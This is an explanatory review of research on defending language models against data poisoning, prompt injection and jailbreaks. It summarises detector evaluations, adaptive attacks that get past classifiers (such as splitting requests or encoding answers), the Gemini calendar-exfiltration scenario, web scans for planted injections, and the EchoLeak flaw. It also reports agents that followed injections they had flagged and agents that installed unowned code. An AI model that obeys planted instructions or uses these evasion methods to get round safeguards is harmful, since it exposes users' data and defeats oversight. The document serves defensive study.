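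Researchers disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in several OpenAI models and also in a small Qwen model, and other researchers reproduced it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, subliminal learning is less of a concern for models trained from scratch, but it would still matter to the many developers who use LoRA or similar methods.

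### Comparing examples with one another

A defender who compares examples can use the repetition that most poisoning depends on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, do this with the responses and ignore the triggers. Their method has four steps:

1. Have a small, separately trained model respond to every input in the dataset.
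2. Mark an example as suspicious if any sentence of its response has little wording in common with the small model's response.
3. Turn the suspicious responses into vectors of word counts that give rare words more weight, and sort the vectors into clusters.
4. Measure how far the responses in each cluster lie from its center. Keep the most spread-out cluster and discard the others.

The last step works because ordinary responses vary, while poisoned ones share the text the attacker wants the model to produce. Suppose 200 translations about different subjects all end with the same insult. Their triggers might be rare words, word combinations or sentence structures, but the shared insult would make the responses more similar to each other.

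On two collections of Chinese–English translations, the method caught between 96% and nearly 100% of the poisoned examples for all three kinds of trigger. It flagged almost no harmless examples, and models trained on the remaining data showed no sign of the backdoor. At its default threshold, ONION caught all the rare-word triggers, but it also flagged 76.5% of the harmless examples in one collection and 85.4% in the other. Translating the inputs into another language and back removed many of the triggers, but the attack still worked between 58% and 83% of the time because the planted responses stayed in the training data.

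The method suits translation because a sentence has only a few good translations, so a small model can provide a useful comparison. Two good answers to an open question may share hardly any wording, which would make many more harmless examples look suspicious. Because the method keeps only one cluster, it could also discard harmless responses that share a standard disclaimer or refusal. More importantly, it depends on poisoned responses resembling one another. The attacks that Davies and colleagues describe use responses that are already common in ordinary data, and the poisoned responses in Furukawa and Oprea's test cover different mathematical topics. Neither set would necessarily form a tight cluster.

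Comparing training examples is a promising way to detect poisoning when the planted behavior produces recognizable text. When the harm lies in how responses relate to requests, the defender has to choose the right features to compare. Larger datasets make weak patterns easier to confirm, but they also contain more harmless ones.

### Examining the trained model

A trained model can provide evidence that the text lacks, because it has learned which features matter. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes activation clustering, which uses a model to screen its own training data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every example through it and records the values in its last hidden layer. The defender then compresses these values, divides the examples into two groups and examines both. The defender hopes that poisoned examples will form their own group, because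 the model reaches its output through the trigger and not through the rest of the text. But the method produces two groups even when there is no poison, and these may only reflect topic or source, as in Fomin's experiments with hidden states.

Another detector, *RAP* (2021), checks how much a small change to the text lowers a text classifier's confidence. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains, the defender first creates a change that clearly lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. The same change has little effect when a trigger is present, because the trigger largely determines the output. For example, the change might lower the probability of a "positive" label from 0.90 to 0.65 for an ordinary review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a triggered one. The detector would flag the triggered review because its score hardly moved.

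RAP doesn't require the trigger to look odd, so it could in principle find one that ONION misses. In tests on sentiment and toxicity classifiers, it outperformed earlier detectors and needed much less computation. RAP is harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes free text and has no fixed set of labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that changes in label probabilities are not an effective signal for such models.

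They also tested GraCeFul, a detector better suited to models that write text. It calculates how each training example would change part of the model, then clusters the examples by those changes. On samples of 10,000 translations, it caught between 34% and 100% of the poisoned examples and flagged 2% to 4% of the harmless ones. When it caught at least 97%, the backdoor disappeared. In one case it caught 84%, and the attack still succeeded 62% of the time.

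Defenders can also inspect a model without its training data, for instance by searching for words that sharply change its behavior. This suits developers who download a finished model. It works best when the trigger is short and the planted behavior is easy to recognize. A search for suspicious words may miss a trigger that is a topic or a style. In theory, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any efficient test.

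## Tests with attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not adapted to the detector. A real attacker can reword a text that fails and try again. Fixed attacks can show that a defense fails, as Pratap and colleagues' audit did for perplexity filters, but a good score against them is little evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses and reported success rates above 90%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026). Several teams have since tested their own defenses in a similar way, and their results give a better idea of how much protection remains.

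### What an adaptive test has to specify

The outcome of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker knows at the start, what feedback they get after each try, and how many tries the test allows.

Attackers who know how a detector works can evade it much more often. Munirathinam develops an open-source set of injection detectors, one of which compares each text with known attacks and uses a table of similar words to recognize paraphrases. This detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker took the table into account. The detection rate of a second detector, which looks for shifts in writing style, also fell from 100% to 0% when attacks were adapted to it. The full set still caught all 20 of the attacks that had fooled the second detector, but those attacks were adapted only to that detector. An attacker who adapted to the whole set might have done better.

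Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees every answer and so learns whether a change helped, while someone who plants an instruction in a web page may learn nothing unless the attack succeeds. Researchers often give their simulated attackers more feedback than either would get, such as a numerical score or a record of what the agent did.

The number of tries matters because small chances add up. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

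1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s at 2%, that is 64% after 50 tries and 98% after 200.

LLMail-Inject was a public competition in which people tried to take over a simulated email assistant by sending it messages. The 2% success rate mentioned earlier comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who pooled the competition's distinct submissions with those from a contest at SaTML, a machine learning security conference. That rate is per submission, so it doesn't show how many contestants eventually succeeded. Each contestant's attempts also weren't independent, since people learn from failures or give up. Damianakis and Psounis also found that LLMail-Inject contestants favored kinds of attack that standard test sets underrepresent, which is another reason to doubt scores on those sets.

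Finally, the test has to count an attack as successful only if the same text gets past the detector and makes the model do what the attacker wants. Changes that help with one can hurt the other. Suppose that of 100 versions of an injection, 60 pass the detector and 40 hijack the model. If the detector flags exactly the 40 that work, the attacker has nothing usable. Testing the two separately would still give a 60% evasion rate and a 40% attack success rate.

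### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defenses

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* compares fixed and adaptive attacks on eight defenses. In the test scenario, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarize a calendar invitation during a conversation that contains the user's passport number. An attacker has planted text in the invitation to make the model copy the number into the shared calendar entry, where the attacker can read it. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the text has to work across many simulated conversations.

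For the fixed test, the researchers used three automated methods to optimize attacks against Gemini with no defense, then ran those attacks with the defense on. For the adaptive test, they left the defense on while optimizing. When the defense was a classifier, an attack counted as a success only if it worked and the classifier missed it. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods.

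| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter on the retrieved text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini judges the retrieved text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| A separate model judges the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| A separate model judges the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Examples of injections added to the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
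| Markers inserted throughout the retrieved text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Adaptation usually helped the attacker, but two of the defenses look better in the adaptive test. The researchers suspect that these defenses gave the optimizer a poor signal, so it failed to find attacks that work. The fixed attacks prove that such attacks exist, so a defense should be judged by the worse of its two scores. By that measure, the perplexity filter is nearly useless here, and the third defense has an attack success rate of 68.2% instead of 14.8%.

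The most effective defense checks whether the model's response makes sense given only the user's request, without using the attacker's text. For example, a request to summarize an invitation gives the model no reason to write a passport number into the invitation. The researchers warn that this defense and some of the others probably fit their simple scenario too closely, because each attack needed only one extra action from the model. A vaguer request would also make it harder to tell which actions are out of place.

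Fixed attacks were even more misleading about the next model, Gemini 2.5, which Google trained partly on examples of injections. In a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers optimized attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario and 53.6% in a similar email scenario. The 18% covers a wider range of tools and private data, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%.

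### A detector for browser agents

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from injections that people had placed on real websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which runs an AI browser agent. Their October 2026 collection contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in a pair differ only in whether they contain an injection, so a detector can't score well by recognizing topics or layouts. About 83% of the injections came from live pages that a browser agent had read.

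Agents read web pages as HTML, Markdown (a simplified text version), or an accessibility tree (an outline of the page made for screen readers). Chen and colleagues tested detectors on all three. One was BrowseSafe-Guard, their own small detector, trained to score a page with an injection higher than its clean copy. The others were general-purpose models prompted to detect injections.

| F1 / harmless pages flagged | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
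|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.98 / 1.4% | 0.93 / 7.4% | 0.93 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.92 / 14.3% | 0.91 / 15.1% | 0.92 / 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.88 / 25.3% | 0.90 / 21.0% | 0.87 / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 / 4.0% | 0.85 / 3.8% | 0.84 / 4.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. The collection also favors detectors in general because of how it was built. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, then kept those that a panel of language models judged to contain an injection. The collection would therefore lack any injection that looked natural enough to escape the classifier, the list and the panel.

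The form of the page affected which attacks the detectors caught, even though every form contained the full injected text. In Markdown, detection fell by 4 percentage points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as attempts to change the agent's role or preferences. One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of attacks when it read pages in the single form that worked best for it, and 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three forms counted as a detection. Checking every form would also add false alarms.

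Models sometimes followed injections that they could recognize. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to check for injections and once as part of a task. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the same page in the separate check. Detection helps only if the system acts on it, for instance by withholding the page.

For the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues gave a simulated attacker up to 64 tries at each of 1,024 tasks. After each failure, one language model analyzed what the agent had done and another revised the injection. Across seven agents with no separate detector, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. The revised ones succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least resistant. Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard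 screening each page and substituting a short notice for any it flagged.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed with the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that succeed within 8 tries | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attacks that succeed within 64 tries | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average number of tries (64 if none succeeds) | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

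BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but after 64 tries, the attacker had succeeded on 862 tasks. The page got past the detector in 848 of them. In the other 14, the attacker succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the goal was to disrupt the user's task. The detector reduced the success rate of attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, from 82.1% to 66.7%. It had less effect on attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer.

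The simulated attacker had unusually good feedback, since someone who plants text on a website can't normally study how a stranger's agent reacted to it. But anyone can set up their own agent to practice on, so the test is a fair model of an attacker who prepares in advance.

### Why one output check had no leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations in April 2026, one of them with no defense. A chatbot had three secrets in its hidden instructions, including a login token, and an AI attacker tried to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and carried the five best attempts into the next round. The chatbot and the attacker both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

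No defense suffered a near-complete leak in the first 25 rounds. In longer runs, all five defenses that worked alone and did not check the output eventually suffered one. The input detector, which combined a list of suspicious patterns with a language model classifier, failed first. It lasted 39 rounds, or about 390 attempts. The other four relied on wording or markers in the prompt and lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. Each long run could have gone differently by chance, so the exact order is less reliable than the general pattern.

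The output check blocks any response that contains a string from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues tested the check alone and with all the other defenses, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. The check works on a short, known list of strings, while an input detector has to recognize every way of asking for them. The check is also ordinary program code, so an attacker's prompt can't change its rule.

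But the perfect score also follows from how they measured leaks. They counted a response as a leak if it contained an exact match for a secret, the chatbot's persona name or a run of at least seven words from the instructions. The check blocks almost exactly the same responses. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in an encoded form, the check would have let it through and the test would have recorded no leak, a weakness Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker used the same score to choose what to pursue, so it had no reason to develop encoded leaks, and the test was not truly adaptive against this defense.

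An exact check can still help, because it takes little compute and stops the simplest leaks. Someone has to list in advance everything that must not appear, which is possible for passwords and account numbers but not for every harmful answer. A check on the chatbot's replies also doesn't stop an injected instruction from making an agent delete a file.

Combining the other defenses also worked better than the paper's main conclusion suggests. With all of them active but no output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.10. A single secret was worth 0.30, so none of the 23 leaks contained one. The same attacker had extracted much more when each defense was used alone.

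### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence that trained guards can hold up against determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They were concerned about non-experts trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works once on one question would be of limited use.

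The "constitution" is a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The training process works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions and answers that cover both the permitted and the forbidden categories.
2. Other steps vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak methods.
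3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The developers train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, and add a large number of ordinary harmless texts to limit false alarms.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate is too high. Changing what the guards block requires editing the list and retraining the guards on new examples.

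For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about dangerous weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had been detailed enough, and try again. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

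None of the 113 submitted jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions. Nine got it to answer more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an unprotected model's answers, no submission succeeded on more than five questions. One submission at first seemed to succeed on all ten, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. Many of the more successful submissions exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

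The main drawback was that this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refuses that much would be hard to jailbreak even with mediocre classifiers. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a chemical weapons constitution, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it let through fewer than 5% of jailbreaks, compared with 86% without the classifiers. But they report no human testing of this version, so the thousands of hours of testing in their paper apply only to the earlier one, which refused far more traffic.

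The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. About 14% of a sample of prompts from the human test succeeded against the model with only its safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. However, this test replayed old prompts, and later attackers found ways around both classifiers.

### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first had people attack a version of the earlier design, this time with a low refusal rate. The attackers found 13 serious breaches, defined as jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions. Four of these got answers to all eight, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The earlier human test had therefore not shown that the design was immune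 to universal jailbreaks.

These attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers, each of which checked only half of the exchange. Some spread the request across harmless text, so the input classifier did not flag it. Others disguised the model's answer so that it made sense only to someone who also had the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the prompt first, then the answer together with the prompt. This exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute.

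The final system reduces computation by checking exchanges in two stages. First, a probe reads the hidden states that the protected model already computes, which adds almost no computation. It passes the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the exchange is blocked. Because the probe only passes exchanges on, its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block anyone.

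| System | Serious breaches | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find their one serious breach, and none of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran without affecting users. That is about 500 refusals per million inputs, compared with about 10,000 false alarms for the detector with a 1% false positive rate in the earlier example. Cunningham and colleagues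 compare their rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but they measured 0.073% for the older design themselves, so most of the progress since then has been in reducing computation.

Weak evidence suggests that the final system is more robust than the older one. At the older system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious breaches, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also involved different protected models and, to some extent, different questions and rewards.

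No tester in the reward program found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system without the probe to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A similar group might also break the final version.

These results still compare well with the others in this section, partly because the task is narrower. The classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects, and the attacker needs many detailed answers. An injection in an email may need to work only once, and the requested action may be harmless in other circumstances. The successful design is also more than an input detector, since it checks the answer and the model's hidden states as well as the prompt.

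### When a higher cost protects

Defenders of detectors often accept that a persistent attacker will get through but argue that detectors are still worthwhile because they make attacks take more effort. The tests support the claim about effort. BrowseSafe-Guard increased the average number of tries by about 75%, and jailbreaking the Constitutional Classifiers took skilled people dozens of hours.

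Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A model that is wrong this often is much less useful to a person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The size of the drop varies, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

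Extra tries help an attacker less when the operator can see them and respond. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of raising an alarm that closes the attacker's account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the account closes is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%. With unlimited tries and no bans, success would be almost certain. With ten accounts, the chance would be about 18%, so bans work better if new accounts are hard to get. Limits on requests per hour also help by giving the operator time to notice.

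Bans also make false alarms more serious. A harmless user who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the rate is 1% per message, and a 5% chance if it is 0.05%. With a 1% rate, an operator would have to wait for several alarms before closing an account, which also gives attackers more tries. Munirathinam proposes keeping a running record for each source, so that a series of texts scoring just below the threshold makes the detector stricter with the next one. In a simple test, ten such texts were enough to get a later, weaker one blocked. The method only works if the source can be recognized, and an attacker can spread attempts across several sources.

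None of this affects an attacker who can practice elsewhere. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are free to download, so anyone can test a text against them repeatedly without the operator knowing. The first attempt the operator sees may be the finished attack. Google's researchers assumed that rate limits and monitoring would not restrict their attacker, and found that a highly effective injection against Gemini 2.0 without defenses cost less than $10 to produce. If a detector raised that cost by 75%, it would still be less than $17.50, and the attacker could send the same text to thousands of people.

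Keeping a detector private makes it harder for attackers to practice against it, but they still can if they can open an account with the same product. An attacker who practices on a similar system may fail if the real one differs. In the calendar scenario, attacks prepared against an undefended Gemini succeeded at most 5.8% of the time once Google added the warning, compared with up to 10.8% for attacks prepared with the warning in place. Both rates are low enough to protect most individual users, but an attacker who sends 10,000 messages at the higher rate would still succeed more than 1,000 times. At that scale, limiting what an agent may do matters more than making attacks slightly harder to prepare.

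## What deployed systems and the open web show

Adaptive tests measure what a skilled attacker could do. Evidence of what people actually attempt comes from researchers who have searched archived web pages for injections and from companies that have described some of the attacks on their own products. Most injections on public web pages are crude and easy to detect by pattern matching, but the attacks that worry companies most read like ordinary work email.

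### Google's search of archived web pages

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google described a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers narrowed down the candidates in three steps:

1. Search for phrases typical of known injections, such as orders to disregard instructions or sentences addressed to any AI reading the page.
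2. Have Gemini judge the intent of the matching text and whether it fit the rest of the page or looked out of place.
3. Have people review the results.

The last two steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. A quoted injection can be identical to a real attack, so a detector that reads only the string cannot tell them apart. The surrounding text usually shows which it is. An order to disregard instructions is unsurprising in a tutorial on prompt injection but very odd on a hotel's booking page. Gemini could use this difference because it classified the match as part of a document. A guard that scans long pages in short segments, as Prompt Guard 2 does, may receive the quoted attack without the paragraph that introduces it.

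A tutorial written for a harmless purpose can still cause harm, because a weak model might follow an instruction that the page only quotes. An operator who lets tutorials through is relying on the model to tell quoted instructions from real ones.

Most of the real injections were not attempts to harm anyone. Some were pranks, including one that told AI assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Some site owners added guidance for AI summaries, which Google considers benign. Others told assistants to recommend their business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page of endless text.

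A few injections were meant to steal data, for example by having an assistant email credentials to the attacker. Others were meant to make it delete the files on a user's computer. Google's researchers thought these simple attempts were unlikely to work. They found little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

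The researchers repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They published no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not, unless a few sites had copied the same text onto many pages. Google takes the trend as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

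Other searches suggest that some attackers are now after money. In the same week as Google's report, the security company Forcepoint described a page that gave AI agents that can make payments full instructions for a PayPal transaction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organized tooling. In July, another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

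### Counting injections in 1.2 billion addresses

The scan of 1.2 billion web addresses mentioned earlier comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026). They considered trained detectors and perplexity, but both needed too much computation for so many pages. Instead, they compiled 3,963 phrases that indicate an injection and searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for all of them at once. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, labeling groups of similar ones together and examining the unresolved ones individually.

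| | Matched a phrase | Confirmed as injections | Share confirmed | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual strings | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% | 1 per 99,000 addresses |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 | 48% | 1 in 124,000 |
| Hosts (roughly, websites) | 999 | 285 | 29% | 1 in 87,000 |

The 43% overstates the phrases' precision on page text because it includes matches in HTTP headers, all of which the reviewers accepted. A server sends headers along with a page, but browsers don't display them, and the reviewers reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers account for 5,408 of the confirmed injections. Only about 30% of the other 22,452 matches were real.

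At rates this low, nearly all of a typical detector's alarms would be false. But the average rate is a poor guide to the risk a particular agent faces, because the injections were concentrated on a few sites. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites would therefore encounter fewer injections than average, while one that collects data from obscure sites could encounter many more.

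Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the injections by purpose. The next table includes 3,312 more that they found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. Some injections have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
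| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The first row includes 157 injections containing commands, such as an order to delete a database. Adding the 13 attempts to obtain secrets gives at most 170 injections that could seriously harm an agent's user. Even if all 170 came from the main scan, the rate would be about one per 7 million addresses.

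Many of the others are attacks only under a broad definition. A website owner who tells AI systems not to train on a page is trying to control their behavior, not to harm whoever sent the agent. Whether a detector should flag that text depends on what the detector's operator wants to prevent, so not every detector should be expected to flag all 12,000.

### Hidden text as a signature

About 87% of the 15,387 injections were invisible to people. Most were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata, and others used tiny or low-contrast text. Some of the low-contrast text may only have been hard to read, since the study's contrast limit was 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a signal, which could help a detector that receives the page's markup. But ordinary websites also contain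 plenty of hidden text, so a useful signature would have to combine invisibility with wording addressed to an AI.

Markup may help the model too. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 1.1% when they received HTML, whose markup shows where an instruction was hidden. Part of that difference comes from errors, which ended 20.3% of the HTML runs, usually because the page was too long for the model. Converting pages to plain text avoids such errors but removes evidence that both the model and a detector could use.

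*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a more recent scan for the security company Signals Corps, examined only the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, nearly all of which pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A detector that relied on the headers' names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites whose headers weren't meant for AI.

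Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models detected the test headers and did not act on them by default. But when the user had asked them to follow the site's instructions, they complied seven times out of nine. The header's effect depended on how much authority the user had given the site, which a detector can't determine from the header.

### Attacks that resemble social engineering

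OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks that are much harder to match. In the company's experience, the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker uses a believable pretext to win someone's cooperation.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a staff reorganization and lists several ordinary tasks. It also describes sending an employee's personal details to an outside service as an approved part of the process. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might cover a new employee process.

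The user's request probably made the attack more effective because it was broad, concerned the same subject as the email, and gave the assistant a reason to look things up. Checking the response against the request worked well in Google's calendar test but would have been less useful here.

According to OpenAI, systems that sort incoming text into injections and ordinary input do not usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. The company compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It does not name any detectors, give detection rates, or say how many trials the 50% is based on. The claim is still plausible, because the three guards that Biswas tested missed most of the planted instructions that changed the task without containing anything harmful.

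The one thing a detector might have flagged is that the email addressed the recipient's AI assistant and claimed to authorize it. Few ordinary emails do that today, but more may as people get used to writing to each other's assistants.

Most injection attempts that OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. For the rest, the company relies on limits to what a deceived agent can do. Google's Workspace team has reached a similar view. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that injection is not a technical problem that a company solves once.

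### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that a deployed classifier can miss a working attack. Copilot can search an organization's email and documents, and an outsider could make it leak private information by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

Microsoft used a classifier to keep injections from reaching the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the classifier passed the email because the instructions in it seemed meant for its recipient. Ravia, whose team discovered the flaw, considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible. Training a better classifier would require many real injections on different subjects and in different styles and languages, and good collections are scarce.

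In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe an attack that got past several protections in turn, including the classifier and a safeguard on links. Bypassing the classifier was necessary, but a later safeguard could still have stopped the leak.

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of a weakness in a real product, but not of a known crime. It also doesn't show how often the classifier failed, which would require knowing how many injections it stopped and how many it missed. Damianakis and Psounis list two other working exploits of AI products, one in GitHub Copilot and one in an agentic browser, but we can't calculate a detection rate from a list of known failures either.

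### What the field evidence leaves out

Both large web scans began with known phrases, so their findings partly reflect the phrases chosen. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task directly, and they advise defenders to look for that pattern first. But many of their search phrases were variations on orders to disregard instructions. An injection worded like OpenAI's example might match none of them. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss implicit, disguised, non-English and new injections, and call the result a lower bound. The scan can't show what share of injections the phrases matched. If it was one in ten, the true prevalence would be about one per 10,000 addresses.

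Some dangerous text contains no injection, so a scan for hostile instructions would miss a file that names the wrong piece of software. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on documentation files that websites publish for AI systems. Files on more than 100 sites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many agents installed automatically. A few dozen companies ran proof-of-concept code this way. Andrews's company later read the same type of file on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on only two.

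The scans also cover only some of the places where agents read text. Common Crawl doesn't contain private email, where both OpenAI's example and EchoLeak arrived, and it lacks most social media. A website can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Classifying visitors is the first step toward showing bots different pages, but the headers aren't evidence that these sites do so.

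Short-lived injections are also easy to miss. If a crawler visits a page once a month, an injection that is online for a single day has about a 1 in 30 chance of being there during a visit, while one that stays up all year is certain to be. This may partly explain why Khodayari and colleagues found that, of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to remove the text quickly.

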